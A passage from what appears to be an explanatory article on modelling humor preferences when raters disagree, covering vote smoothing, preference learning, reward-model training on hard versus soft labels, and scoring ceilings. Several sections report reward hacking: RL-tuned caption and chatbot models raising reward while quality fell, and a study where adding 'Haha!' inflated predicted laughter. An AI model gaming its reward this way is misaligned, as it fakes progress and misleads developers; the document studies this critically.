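| 15 of 25 | 60% | 41% to 77% | 59% | 57% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% | 60% | 59% |

Smoothing makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it will underrate the occasional joke that everyone really does love. The estimates also remain very uncertain. Even with nine well-chosen imaginary votes added, the 95% range for the three-to-two joke is about 28% to 78%.

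Soft labels leave out the number of votes, but Gruber and colleagues describe a kind of label that can reflect it, a distribution over possible vote shares. If we add one imaginary vote to each side, three votes in five give the distribution Beta(4, 3), and 60 votes in 100 give Beta(61, 41). Both have an average near 60%, but the second is much narrower. They observe that researchers have studied this kind of label least. A dataset can provide the same information by publishing the vote counts.

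### Borrowing votes from similar jokes

The imaginary votes can also reflect what raters thought of similar jokes. If 45% of a dataset's answers about puns are "funny", an estimate for a new pun should start from 45%, even if the average for all jokes is 50%. Gaussian process preference learning applies the same idea using degrees of similarity instead of fixed categories.

Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Humorousness and Metaphor Novelty with Gaussian Process Preference Learning*, tested the method on 4,030 short texts. Of these, 3,398 were jokes, mostly puns, and the rest were proverbs and aphorisms. The texts form about 8.1 million possible pairs, so the team used only 28,210, with each text in 14 pairs. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers said which text, if either, was funnier.

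The method gives every text a funniness score. Before it uses any votes, it assumes that texts with similar features, including numerical representations of their words' meanings, have similar scores. Each vote then changes the scores of the two texts in the pair and, by smaller amounts, the scores of texts that resemble them. A text that nobody has judged therefore gets an estimate based on similar texts.

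To predict a choice, the method compares two scores and allows for how uncertain they are. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, give the formula as

P(A beats B) = Φ((f_A - f_B) / √(1 + C_AA + C_BB - 2C_AB))

Here f_A and f_B are the estimated scores, C_AA and C_BB are variances that measure the uncertainty in each score, and C_AB measures how much the errors in the two scores vary together. The function Φ uses a bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If A leads by 0.5 and many votes have made both scores precise, the C terms are close to zero and A's chance of winning is 69%. If A has the same lead but each score has a variance of 1 and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 61%. Like imaginary votes, the formula pulls predictions toward 50/50 when there is little evidence.

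Simpson and colleagues compared this method with a simple count, the share of a text's comparisons that it won minus the share it lost. The count is crude when votes are scarce, because a text that wins its only comparison gets a perfect score. They found that their method ranked texts better in that situation, and they report a correlation of 0.56 with the gold ranking.

That gold ranking is the simple count applied to all the votes. To check it, the team made a second ranking from only one worker's vote per pair, which correlated at 0.81 with the full one. That correlation overstates the one-vote ranking's reliability, because the full ranking's five votes per pair include that same vote. Correcting for the overlap gives a reliability of about 0.57 for the one-vote ranking and about 0.87 for the full one.

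The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, far higher than the values for funniness in other studies, but this probably doesn't measure agreement between individual votes. If workers had agreed that closely about each pair, one vote per pair would have reproduced the full ranking at more than 0.90. The ranking is reliable mainly because each text's position is based on 70 votes, whereas the split for any one pair is based on five.

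Borrowing from similar jokes only helps if the features capture what makes a joke funny. "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" has nearly the same words as "I used to be a banker, but I lost focus", which isn't a pun. A method that averages word meanings would probably give the two sentences similar scores. In *Predicting the Humorousness of Tweets Using Gaussian Process Preference Learning*, the same researchers applied their method to Spanish tweets. The scores correlated at 0.52 with people's ratings when the word representations came from Twitter, but at almost zero when they came from more standard sources such as Wikipedia and news.

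The Spanish data had ratings instead of comparisons, so the team converted the average ratings into pairwise comparisons. A pair of tweets averaging 3.0 and 2.9 then counted the same as a pair averaging 5 and 1. The method's typical error was 1.81 points, compared with 0.74 for the competition's winner, and the paper suggests that losing the size of the differences was one cause. The scores are weak evidence for this, because much of the error may come from failing to recognize which tweets were jokes. A baseline that guessed 3.0 for every tweet had an error of 2.455, but its error could not exceed 2 if all the correct ratings were between 1 and 5. The test must therefore have included tweets that weren't humorous and counted them as 0.

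Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) used the English data in *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, a competition called Learning with Disagreements. They kept 9,916 of the pairs for training and collected five votes on each of 7,000 new pairs, made from 1,000 puns. Systems had to predict the winner of each pair and the vote shares, which served as soft labels without smoothing. Over 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted final results. For humor, that group used the organizers' baseline, Gaussian process preference learning.

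The baseline was only slightly better than guessing at picking winners, with an F1 score of 0.557 compared with about 0.50 for guessing. The organizers scored its predicted vote shares using cross-entropy, which penalizes assigning low probability to answers that people chose. The baseline scored 0.728, slightly worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 50/50 for every pair, assuming natural logarithms. Every text in the new test was a pun, which probably made it harder than the original data, where some jokes were compared with proverbs.

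The group that entered scored 3.697, apparently with the same model. Uma and colleagues suggest that the group may have submitted definite winners instead of probabilities, which could explain the score because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

### Predicting an audience and predicting a person

A 60/40 prediction can be accurate for an audience but nearly useless for predicting what any one person in it will choose. As the Bradley-Terry example showed, such a split can come from people who all lean slightly toward joke A or from two groups with opposite tastes. Suppose 60% of a divided audience picks A 98% of the time, and the rest pick B 98% of the time. Someone who knew each person's taste could predict 98% of the choices in that audience, but at most 60% if everyone leaned slightly toward A.

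Like the Bradley-Terry model, the Gaussian process method used for the pun data gives each joke one score, so it can't tell these audiences apart. Simpson and Gurevych extended it by giving each combination of a joke and a person its own score:

score = t(joke) + v_1(joke) × w_1(person) + v_2(joke) × w_2(person) + ...

The first term, t, is the joke's general appeal. Each v measures some quality of the joke, such as how dark it is, and the matching w measures how much the person likes that quality. The software learns these qualities from the votes, so they have no names. If most of the people who judged a dark joke love dark humor, the model can attribute part of the joke's success to their taste and lower its estimate of the joke's general appeal.

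Simpson and Gurevych tested the model on recommendations and on judgments of how convincing arguments are, but not on jokes. They found that modeling personal preferences improved predictions of the consensus, and modeling the consensus improved predictions for individuals. For a rater with no votes, the model can use only the consensus and any other information about the person. In the DistilBERT experiment described earlier, a detailed description of each rater didn't improve predictions for new raters, so a joke app would probably need a few ratings from each user.

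A consensus score is also different from an audience's distribution. In the divided audience above, 60% of people favor A by 2 points and 40% favor B by 2 points, so A leads by 0.4 on average. The formula turns that lead into a 66% chance of picking A, but only 60% of the audience's choices go to A. Predicting each person's choice and then averaging the predictions gives the right share.

### Predicting which jokes divide people

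In one part of HaHackathon, their 2021 SemEval competition, Meaney and colleagues tested whether systems could predict from a joke's text alone if its humor ratings would show high disagreement. They called a joke controversial if the variance of its ratings was above 1.79, the median for the training set.

The best F1 among the 36 entries was 0.630. Labeling every joke controversial would give 0.624, and five of the 14 leading entries have exactly the scores this strategy produces. Those five labeled 45% of the jokes correctly. Labeling every joke not controversial would have been correct for 55% of them, a higher accuracy than any of the 14 leading entries achieved.

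The organizers concluded that the systems were learning something. The winner's scores support this slightly. They imply that it labeled 562 of the 615 test jokes controversial and the other 53 uncontroversial, and that it was right about 39 of those 53, or 74%. Of all the jokes, 55% were uncontroversial. But the winner was the best of 36 entries, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

The labels may account for part of the difficulty. Raters who said a text wasn't humorous gave it no rating, so each joke had between 10 and 20 ratings. For a joke with an average near 2.2 and a fairly typical spread of ratings, the variance measured from 15 people has a standard error of about 0.55. A joke with a true variance of 2.1, which is above the cut-off, would fall below it in about three out of ten such panels. Because the cut-off is the median, half of the training jokes count as controversial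 even if they all divide people equally.

How many labels are due to chance depends on how much the jokes' true variances differ, which the paper doesn't estimate. If they differ about as much as chance alone makes the measured variances differ, a second panel would give the same label to two-thirds of the jokes, and even a system that knew every joke's true variance would match 75% of the labels. If the true variances differ half as much, those figures fall to 56% and 65%. The team could use its existing ratings to estimate how much the true variances differ, by splitting each joke's raters into two random groups and checking how well the two groups' variances agree.

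The definition also misses some disagreement. If 11 people give a text a 3 and 9 say it isn't humorous, the variance of the ratings is zero and the text counts as uncontroversial. If the 9 counted as zeros, the variance would be above 2.2 and the text would be controversial. Predicting the full spread of answers, including "not humorous", would show disagreement about both whether a text is humorous and how humorous it is, and wouldn't need a cut-off.

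### Are gold labels samples of preferences?

Tikhonov and Ivanov's claim requires that gold labels depend on who happened to be on the panel, and that raters differ because their preferences differ. The first part is hard to dispute because the panels are small. The evidence for the second is weaker, although stable scores on the 3WD humor test show that people have lasting tastes in jokes.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognize which of four annotators had labeled a pair of sentences and explained the label. The software was right about 57% of the time from one label and explanation and 96% from a group of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The annotators' habits were therefore consistent, but hard to detect from a single answer.

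However, many of those habits concern how annotators write. Features such as the length and wording of the explanations were enough to identify the annotator 50% of the time. The study also appears to use the same 500 items as Chew and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. They show that annotators can differ in stable ways, but not how much of a split vote on a joke comes from taste.

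Careless votes also distort a distribution. If 80% of an audience likes a joke but 10% of the votes are coin tosses, the expected share of positive votes falls to 77%. The majority of a large panel would still be correct, which is an advantage of majority labels. But a team can measure this kind of error with repeated ratings and correct for it. In the example, removing the coin tosses gives (0.77 - 0.05)/0.90, or 80%.

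This reply fits the term "human label variation", which Barbara Plank introduced in 2022 and which covers legitimate disagreement but not error. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Zhang and others (not the caption researchers) of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases. Gruber and colleagues are more cautious and don't assume that observed variation is either signal or noise. I think their caution is right for humor, since the errors in humor votes may be very different from those in chatbot preferences. Until a team removes or corrects for careless votes, only part of its distribution of responses reflects preferences.

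A distribution also describes only the audience that voted, and people who use the dataset may want to amuse a different one. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are under 40, and 60 of them like a joke, while only 8 of the 20 older raters do. The raw share is 68%. If the real audience has equal numbers of younger and older people, the correct estimate is the average of the two groups' rates, 75% and 40%, which is 57.5%.

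Majority labels depend on the audience just as much, but they hide this dependence. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population, recruiting people from each part of it and, if necessary, reweighting the answers as in this example. Reweighting can't help if a group is missing from the panel or if the dataset didn't record who belonged to that group. It also doesn't guarantee that the labels will transfer to another audience.

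Some questions about humor have right answers. If a text contains a pun and three of five raters miss it, the two who saw it are correct. The same is true of questions about what a writer intended. Meaney and colleagues give the example of a tweet from a humorous account, whose author claims to do things like fluffing pillows to avoid overeating. Slightly less than half of the raters said it was meant to be humorous, so its gold label is "not humorous". All of the top ten systems classified it as humorous, and the organizers think they were arguably right.

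The claim about samples is much stronger for funniness than for wordplay or intent. Raters in the HaHackathon data agreed much more about whether a text was meant to be humorous (alpha 0.736) than about how funny it was (0.124), though texts that were obviously not jokes probably raised the first figure. When a question has one answer, a vote of nine to one is evidence about that answer and doesn't make it 90% true, so methods that estimate each rater's accuracy are more suitable. People can reasonably disagree even about questions that seem objective, and Gruber and colleagues list examples such as identifying parts of speech. A pun's second meaning may likewise be too faint for everyone to accept, but some disagreements are still mistakes rather than differences in preference.

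Finally, a product may need a single decision, such as which joke to tell. Xu and colleagues answer this kind of objection to keeping the full distribution by pointing to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. For jokes, keeping the dissent can also improve the decision. A company might want to avoid any joke that more than 20% of its audience would rate 1 out of 5. Joke A from the start of this section passes because everyone gives it a 3, while joke B fails because half the audience gives it a 1. Both jokes average 3.0, so the average can't separate them. If a product only needs to know which of two jokes more people prefer, a majority label is enough, provided the panel was large enough to trust.

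## Training a reward model on disputed jokes

Suppose 60% of an audience prefers joke A to joke B, and a developer wants to train a reward model on this pair. The training label could be the majority's choice, the vote shares or each person's vote. All three work with the Bradley-Terry model, but they don't all produce the same scores.

### Score gaps from hard and soft labels

During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and the software adjusts the scores to lower it. For one pair, let d be the score gap r_A - r_B, let p be the chance of A winning that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that gap, and let q be the share of the label that goes to A. The loss is

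L = -q ln(p) - (1 - q) ln(1 - p)

Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the gap widens, is

dL/dd = p - q

The software widens the gap d when p is below the soft label q, narrows it when p is above q, and stops when they are equal, which happens at d = ln(q/(1 - q)). For a soft label of 60%, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

A hard label sets q to 1. Since p is always below 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss. At a gap of 5, the model gives A a 99.3% chance of winning, and its loss on the hard label is only 0.007. Its loss on the audience's actual votes is 2.01. The correct gap would give a loss of 0.67, and equal scores for both jokes would give 0.69. So the model picks the right winner, but its probabilities are much worse than 50/50 guesses.

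In practice the gap between two jokes' scores stays finite, partly because developers stop training early and partly because the model scores jokes by their text, so similar jokes affect each other's scores. Suppose the training data contain many 60/40 pairs that the model can't tell apart, and a separate panel of five labels each pair by majority vote. The panels choose the more popular joke 68% of the time, so the model learns to predict a 68% preference instead of 60%.

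| Label for each 60/40 pair | Learned chance that A wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | 60% | 0.405 |
| Vote shares | 60% | 0.405 |
| Majority of 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of 25 | 85% | 1.7 |
| Majority of the whole audience | Approaches 100% | No limit |

With majority labels, a larger panel names the winner more reliably but makes the score gap less accurate.

Training on each vote separately avoids this. If three of five people choose A, their gradients add up to 3(p - 1) + 2p = 5(p - 0.6), which is five times the gradient of the 60% soft label. If only one person judges each pair, the gradient is p - 1 for a vote for A and p for a vote for B. When 60% of the audience prefers A, this averages p - 0.6, so one vote per pair gives the right gradient on average, with more random variation. The only other difference from soft labels is that pairs with more votes count for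 more, unless the software divides by the number of votes.

Vote shares from small panels can still be equivalent to hard labels. If all five people choose A, the raw share is 100% and the gap again has no limit. Adding one imaginary vote for each joke, as in the smoothing described earlier, lowers the share to 6/7 and the target gap to 1.79.

Discarding ties also widens gaps. Suppose 30 visitors choose A, 20 choose B and 50 answer "both are good". Without the ties, the split is 60/40 and the gap is 0.405. If each tie counts as half a vote for each joke, the split is 55/45 and the gap is 0.20. The gap of 0.405 describes only the visitors who had a preference, which may be what a developer wants, but it overstates how much the choice of joke matters to visitors as a whole.

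### When votes contain errors

Now suppose 80% of the audience prefers A, but raters press the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever joke they prefer. A then receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the votes. If t is the true share and e is the error rate,

recorded share = e + (1 - 2e)t

The score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher, as it would with any error rate below 50%. The ranking of a whole set of jokes also stays unchanged if raters compare every pair equally often, because the same formula applies to each joke's average share of wins.

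These errors shrink the reward gap most when preferences are strong. A 60/40 pair loses about 40% of its gap, and a 95/5 pair loses almost 60%. Even a joke that everybody prefers gets only 80% of the votes, so its gap can't exceed 1.39. Smaller gaps don't matter to a developer who only picks the highest-scoring joke, but they can matter in reinforcement learning, where the software repeatedly adjusts a language model to increase its reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from its starting point, and smaller reward gaps make that penalty relatively stronger.

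If a team knows the error rate e, it can replace p in the loss with e + (1 - 2e)p, which restores the gap of 1.39. The team can estimate e by asking people the same questions twice. If tastes are stable, a person who errs 20% of the time will contradict an earlier choice on 32% of repeated pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

Errors that depend on the joke are more dangerous because they can reverse the preference. Suppose 60% of people who read both jokes prefer A, but 30% of the votes come from people who skip A because it is long and choose B. A's share is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The reward gap changes from 0.405 in A's favor to 0.32 in B's, and collecting more votes makes the wrong answer look more certain. The order reverses once more than one vote in six comes from someone who didn't read A.

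Survey design can sometimes make this kind of error harmless. If careless raters always choose the first joke, showing each pair in random order makes their votes random. Random order doesn't help with people who avoid long jokes, but including a few long texts that are obviously not jokes would identify them.

### One score for two audiences

Even error-free votes can produce a misleading score if the audience is divided. Suppose 60% of people rate a mild joke 3 out of 5 and a dark joke 2, while the other 40% rate the mild joke 3 and the dark joke 5. The mild joke wins 60% of the votes, so a reward model scores it 0.405 higher. But the dark joke has the higher average rating, 3.2 against 3.0, because its fans prefer it by two points while everyone else prefers the mild joke by only one.

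A vote counts the same whether the voter slightly prefers a joke or loves it. If the fans rated the dark joke 4 instead of 5, its average would fall to 2.8, below the mild joke's, but no votes would change. A team that wants to maximize average enjoyment therefore needs ratings as well as votes.

The scores also depend on which other jokes are in the training data. Suppose we add a weak joke. The majority ranks the three jokes mild, dark, weak, and the minority ranks them dark, weak, mild.

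| Joke | Share against the mild joke | Share against the dark joke | Share against the weak joke | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | n/a | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Dark | 40% | n/a | 100% | 70% |
| Weak | 40% | 0% | n/a | 20% |

If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the jokes by the average share of votes each one wins. The fitted scores are 0 for the weak joke, 1.24 for the mild one and 1.55 for the dark one. Adding the weak joke has therefore reversed the model's ranking of the other two. The model now gives the dark joke a 58% chance of beating the mild one, although 60% of people still prefer the mild one.

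Ranking by average share of wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry training implicitly applies the Borda count when the data have "hidden context", and that the result can differ from maximizing average satisfaction. Hidden context is anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Here, the hidden context is the rater's group.

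If a joke app knows each user's group, it can score jokes separately for each group. Giving the majority the mild joke and the minority the dark one would produce an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for showing everyone the better of the two jokes. If the app doesn't know users' groups, it has to choose between a joke that more people prefer and one that fewer people prefer but like more strongly. Training a reward model on votes makes that choice implicitly, so the developer may not notice it.

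### Training on New Yorker captions

Zhang and colleagues used the magazine's caption ratings to train reward models and caption-writing systems. They kept a pair of captions only if the average ratings differed by at least

3 × √(STD_A² + STD_B²)

The paper defines STD as the standard deviation of a caption's scores. If STD is the spread of individual ratings, almost no pair could qualify. On a scale from 1 to 3, even against a caption that everyone rated 1, a winner would need an average of at least 1.9, and it could qualify at 1.9 only if it had no ratings of 3. But the top ten captions in a contest average only 1.82, and the team drew 1,000 pairs from each contest. The formula makes much more sense if STD is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average. With a typical spread of 0.5, a caption with 821 ratings and one with 85 would then need averages about 0.17 points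 apart to qualify.

On that reading, the filter removes nearly all pairs whose order could be due to chance, but it keeps pairs that people disagree about. If ratings follow a bell curve and two captions differ by 0.17 points, a random rating of the higher-rated caption beats a random rating of the other only about 60% of the time. The training label still marks one caption as funnier, so it has the problem of hard labels described above.

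After a filter removed the uncertain pairs, the reward model ranked 74% of the remaining pairs correctly, and the six alternatives tested all scored between 72% and 74%. Because of this filtering, chance differences between raters can't explain most of the errors.

The team then tried three ways of using the preference data to improve Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023. The first was reinforcement learning with the reward model. The second, best-of-N sampling, generated 50 captions per cartoon and kept the ten with the highest rewards. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred captions more likely relative to rejected ones.

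For each contest, versions of GPT-4 compared ten machine-written captions with ten human captions from the middle of the ranking. In one test, the model chose the funnier group overall. In the other, it picked the best caption from each group and compared those two.

| System | Wins, whole group | Wins, best caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 13.2% |
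| Best of 50 samples | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% |

Reinforcement learning made little difference on either test. Best-of-N sampling did better on whole groups but not on best captions, which suggests that the reward model was better at avoiding bad captions than at finding excellent ones. DPO's improvement on best captions is the clearest in the table. The tests covered only 91 cartoons, so each win rate in the first column has a standard error of about 5 points. Best-of-N's advantage over reinforcement learning could therefore be partly luck.

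During the reinforcement learning run, the average reward rose from 0.006 to 0.259 over 50 iterations. But the win rate for whole groups rose from 17.0% to 24.7% in the first ten iterations, then fell to 5.0% by the fiftieth. The win rate started below the original model's 25.8% because this training method needed a simpler prompt. The table uses the result from the tenth iteration. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the team chose each system's best version using the same kind of GPT-4 comparison.

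Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model could rank ordinary captions but gave unreliable scores to unusual ones. Reinforcement learning can train the model to write strange captions that get undeserved high rewards, whereas best-of-N sampling only chooses among captions the original model would write. They add that a small change in wording can ruin a joke. Both explanations are plausible. Noisy labels alone can't account for the result, since best-of-N sampling used the same reward model. The hard labels may have contributed, but the team didn't train a reward model on vote shares for comparison.

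Zhou and colleagues later used the same contest to train GPT-4o to choose the funnier of two captions. The model takes both captions as input together, so it isn't a Bradley-Terry reward model. The training set had 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons. Half the pairs were easy and half were close, with gaps in rank like those in the pairs the five caption experts judged. The test used 100 other cartoons.

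| Version of GPT-4o | Easy pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, with explanations of the jokes | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| Trained on pairs, without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| Trained on pairs, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |

Another model, o1-preview, wrote the explanations of why the jokes were funny. Training on preference data without these explanations worked better than prompting with them, so the preference data seem to have contributed something the explanations did not. Correcting errors in the cartoon descriptions also raised the trained model's accuracy on easy pairs from 81.3% to 84.7%.

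The team also used prompts to tell GPT-4o whose taste to follow, describing New Yorker readers, a sociologist, a computer science student and others. On easy pairs, accuracy ranged from 70% to 77%, compared with 73.5% without a description. Most of these tests used 200 pairs, so differences of a few points could be chance. GPT-4o's choices with the computer science prompt matched its choices with the other prompts 88% of the time, although real people from these groups would presumably differ more. For this task, several thousand examples of an audience's choices helped far more than a description of the audience.

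Accuracy rose about half as much on close pairs as on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues trained on hard labels and reported only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model's probabilities reflect how divided readers are. A model that assigns 51% probability to each correct answer has the same accuracy as one that assigns 99%.

### Does a preference model work for another audience?

Tikhonov and Ivanov built a preference model that developers can inspect. They asked a language model to describe how the two jokes in each training pair differed, grouped thousands of these descriptions, and reduced them to 17 features, such as wordplay, dark humor and a clear punchline. For each new pair, a language model judges which joke has more of each feature. A simple regression then weights the features to predict which joke people chose.

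They trained versions on three sets of preferences: Reddit votes, judgments by workers hired through the data-labeling company Scale AI, and choices by visitors to Humor Arena. The table shows how often each version predicted the preferred joke. When the training and test data came from the same set, they tested on pairs held back from training.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
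|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Reward models are 64% to 83% accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 51% to 72% accurate when tested on a different one. The model trained on Reddit votes is almost useless on other datasets, so even a large supply of votes from one website may not predict what another audience finds funny.

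Differences in taste may not cause the whole drop, because the sets also contain different jokes. Humor Arena has only machine-written one-liners, while the Scale AI set mixes human and machine jokes. Reddit scores also depend on timing and visibility. The model trained on Scale AI data predicts Reddit preferences better than Scale AI preferences, which suggests that some sets are harder to predict. To isolate taste, a team would have to show the same jokes to two audiences, train a model on each audience's labels, and test both models on both sets of labels.

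The same paper reports puzzlingly low baselines. A language model asked which joke was better matched people's choices only 41% of the time on Reddit, 32% on the Scale AI set and 37% on Humor Arena. If it named a winner every time, reversing its answers would give 68% on the Scale AI set, more than the trained model's 64%. Perhaps the language model consistently picked the jokes people liked less, or the software reversed some labels or counted unclear answers as wrong. The paper doesn't explain the result, so beating this baseline is weak evidence that the trained model works well.

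Tikhonov and Ivanov also tested whether to compute the features by having the language model score each joke alone or compare the two jokes directly. Comparison worked better in all three sets, by 6 to 32 points. They take this as evidence that relative judgments are more stable than absolute ratings, but both versions learned from the same human choices. The result can therefore help a team decide how to prompt a language model, but not whether people should rate jokes or compare them.

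Their system, which used the preferences from Humor Arena to choose among candidate jokes, came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish at MWAHAHA. That is encouraging because people judged the competition. But the team didn't also enter a version that chose candidates at random, so the ranking doesn't show how much the preference model helped and how much the success was due to good candidate jokes.

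### Predicting how opinions spread

One score per joke can't distinguish an audience with mild preferences from one whose members have opposite tastes. Several newer methods also try to predict the spread of opinions.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each text an average reward r and a spread s, and assume that people's reactions follow a bell curve. The chance that a reader prefers A is

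P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A - r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Votes alone can't determine both a joke's average and its spread, because multiplying every average and spread by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction. If jokes A and B have averages of 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If the averages are 3 and 0 and both spreads are 3, A still wins 76% of the time.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two anchors, which are thresholds on the reward scale. Suppose a joke rated above 0 is at least slightly funny and one rated above 1 is very funny. If 84% of people place a joke above 0 and 16% place it above 1, the bell curve has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. If the figures for another joke are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is about 2. The second joke divides people much more, even though a vote between the two would be a tie.

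A developer can then choose jokes by a percentile instead of the average. The first joke scores higher at the 20th percentile of reactions (0.08 against -1.16), and the second scores higher at the 80th (2.16 against 0.92). Fang and colleagues found that selecting by lower percentiles produced better chatbot answers, but doing the same with jokes would favor mild ones.

Their experiments used general chatbot answers. They trained versions of Llama 3, a family of open language models, on four preference datasets with split votes. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter model trained on one of these datasets, MultiPref. In most RewardBench pairs, one answer is clearly better, while PPE-P tests preferences between chatbot answers. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score at most 0.25.

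| Training method | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Average and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| Average and spread, two anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |

On PPE-P, which is closer to judging jokes, the ordinary model trained on vote shares did best. The model trained on majority labels gave worse probabilities than guessing 50% every time, as expected from the derivation above. Fang and colleagues also confirmed directly that training on vote shares produced smaller score gaps. Anchors helped much more on RewardBench, and on another dataset they improved results on both benchmarks.

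Fang and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model as the judge. The two Bradley-Terry models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but quality fell quickly during reinforcement learning with the model trained on majority labels. They attribute this drop to reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing better work. The drop resembles what happened to the New Yorker captions and is better evidence that hard labels can contribute to the problem, though the judge wasn't human.

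The anchors in these experiments came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the spread may partly reflect uncertainty about those systems' scores. Humor researchers could get anchors from people instead. The caption contest's three grades already provide two thresholds, and Fang and colleagues found that anchors for only half of the training texts were nearly as useful as a full set.

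A bell curve still has only one peak, so it can't fully describe reactions to a joke that half the audience loves and half hates. Wang and colleagues produce rewards with a diffusion model, the kind of system that creates images by gradually removing random noise. For each text, the model starts from noise and arrives at one possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have several peaks.

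They compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of chatbot answers. For helpfulness, the predicted distributions were closer to the human ones on all three measures than a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, they were closer on only one of the three. A second peak in a predicted distribution is only a weak sign that people disagree. The predictions had more than one peak for 63% of the answers that received both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters nearly agreed.

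A team can also use the predicted spread to decide which of the model's choices not to trust. In one test of helpfulness, setting aside the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. A joke app could set aside its most uncertain pairs too and ask people to judge them. But when training on votes alone, Wang and colleagues gave the winner and loser of each pair artificial rewards a fixed distance apart, however close the vote was. A humor team would therefore benefit more from this method if it had several ratings for each joke.

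A third approach drops the single score. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train LLM judges, which are language models that compare texts in place of people, to state the share of an audience that would prefer the second text. After each vote, the judge receives a reward of

1 - (stated share - vote)²

where the vote is 1 if the person preferred the second text and 0 otherwise. If the true share is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75, and stating 100% earns 0.60. The true share always earns the most, so the method can learn from one vote per pair. However, the difference between 0.76 and 0.75 is small, so it may take many votes to learn that a close split isn't an even one.

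Because the judge reads both jokes together, it could learn that 60% of people prefer the mild joke to the dark one, whatever other jokes are in the training data. But it doesn't give each joke a single score for ranking, and its answers for different pairs may contradict one another.

With the same total number of votes, one vote on each of 50,000 prompts gave better results in most comparisons than ten votes on each of 5,000. The two groups also used different training methods, which may explain part of the difference. For one of the two judges, a much simpler fix came close to the best full training method. Dividing the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers by one constant, chosen to fit held-out labels, reduced the average squared error from 0.116 to 0.084, compared with 0.076 for the best method. Developers could try this first on an overconfident humor model, although it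 can't change which of two jokes the model scores higher.

The votes in that study came from Gemini, another language model, playing randomly chosen personas. In the New Yorker tests, GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers whichever persona it received, so votes like these may be a poor substitute for a real audience. All three methods were trained on general chatbot tasks, and it is unclear how well they would predict reactions to jokes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on smoothed vote shares is the better starting point for a team with several votes per pair.

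### Predicted laughter as a reward

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so some developers would like to reward a model for laughter that another model predicts. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried this in simulated conversations between two language models working on office tasks. A third model played the audience, and the model in training received more reward the more likely the audience's next response was to begin with laughter.

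Larson found that adding "Haha!" to a reply greatly increased the predicted laughter without making the reply any funnier. Laughter from the other speaker had a similar effect. Removing written laughter from the audience model's copy of the conversation stopped most of these cues from working, but some emoji still raised the prediction. Larson had added the cues deliberately as a test, and he found no sign that the trained model had learned to exploit those that still worked.

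The overall score improved clearly after the final training run, but that score also rewarded staying on topic and avoiding repetition. The part based on predicted laughter improved only slightly and missed the target Larson had set in advance. No people rated the conversations, so the study can't show whether the model became funnier.

Predicted laughter also isn't tied to a particular audience, so a team can't check whether it represents 60% of adults in the United States or a few enthusiasts without asking some of those people. A team that uses predicted laughter to save money should still have people rate a sample of new jokes at several points during training, because in the New Yorker experiment the reward kept rising long after the captions had begun to get worse.

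## Scoring a model against people who disagree

If 60% of an audience prefers joke A to joke B, a model that picks A will match 60% of their choices. Picking B would match only 40%, so 60% is the ceiling for that pair, the best score any predictor could reach. A team needs to know the ceiling for its test before calling a humor model good or bad.

### How high a score can go

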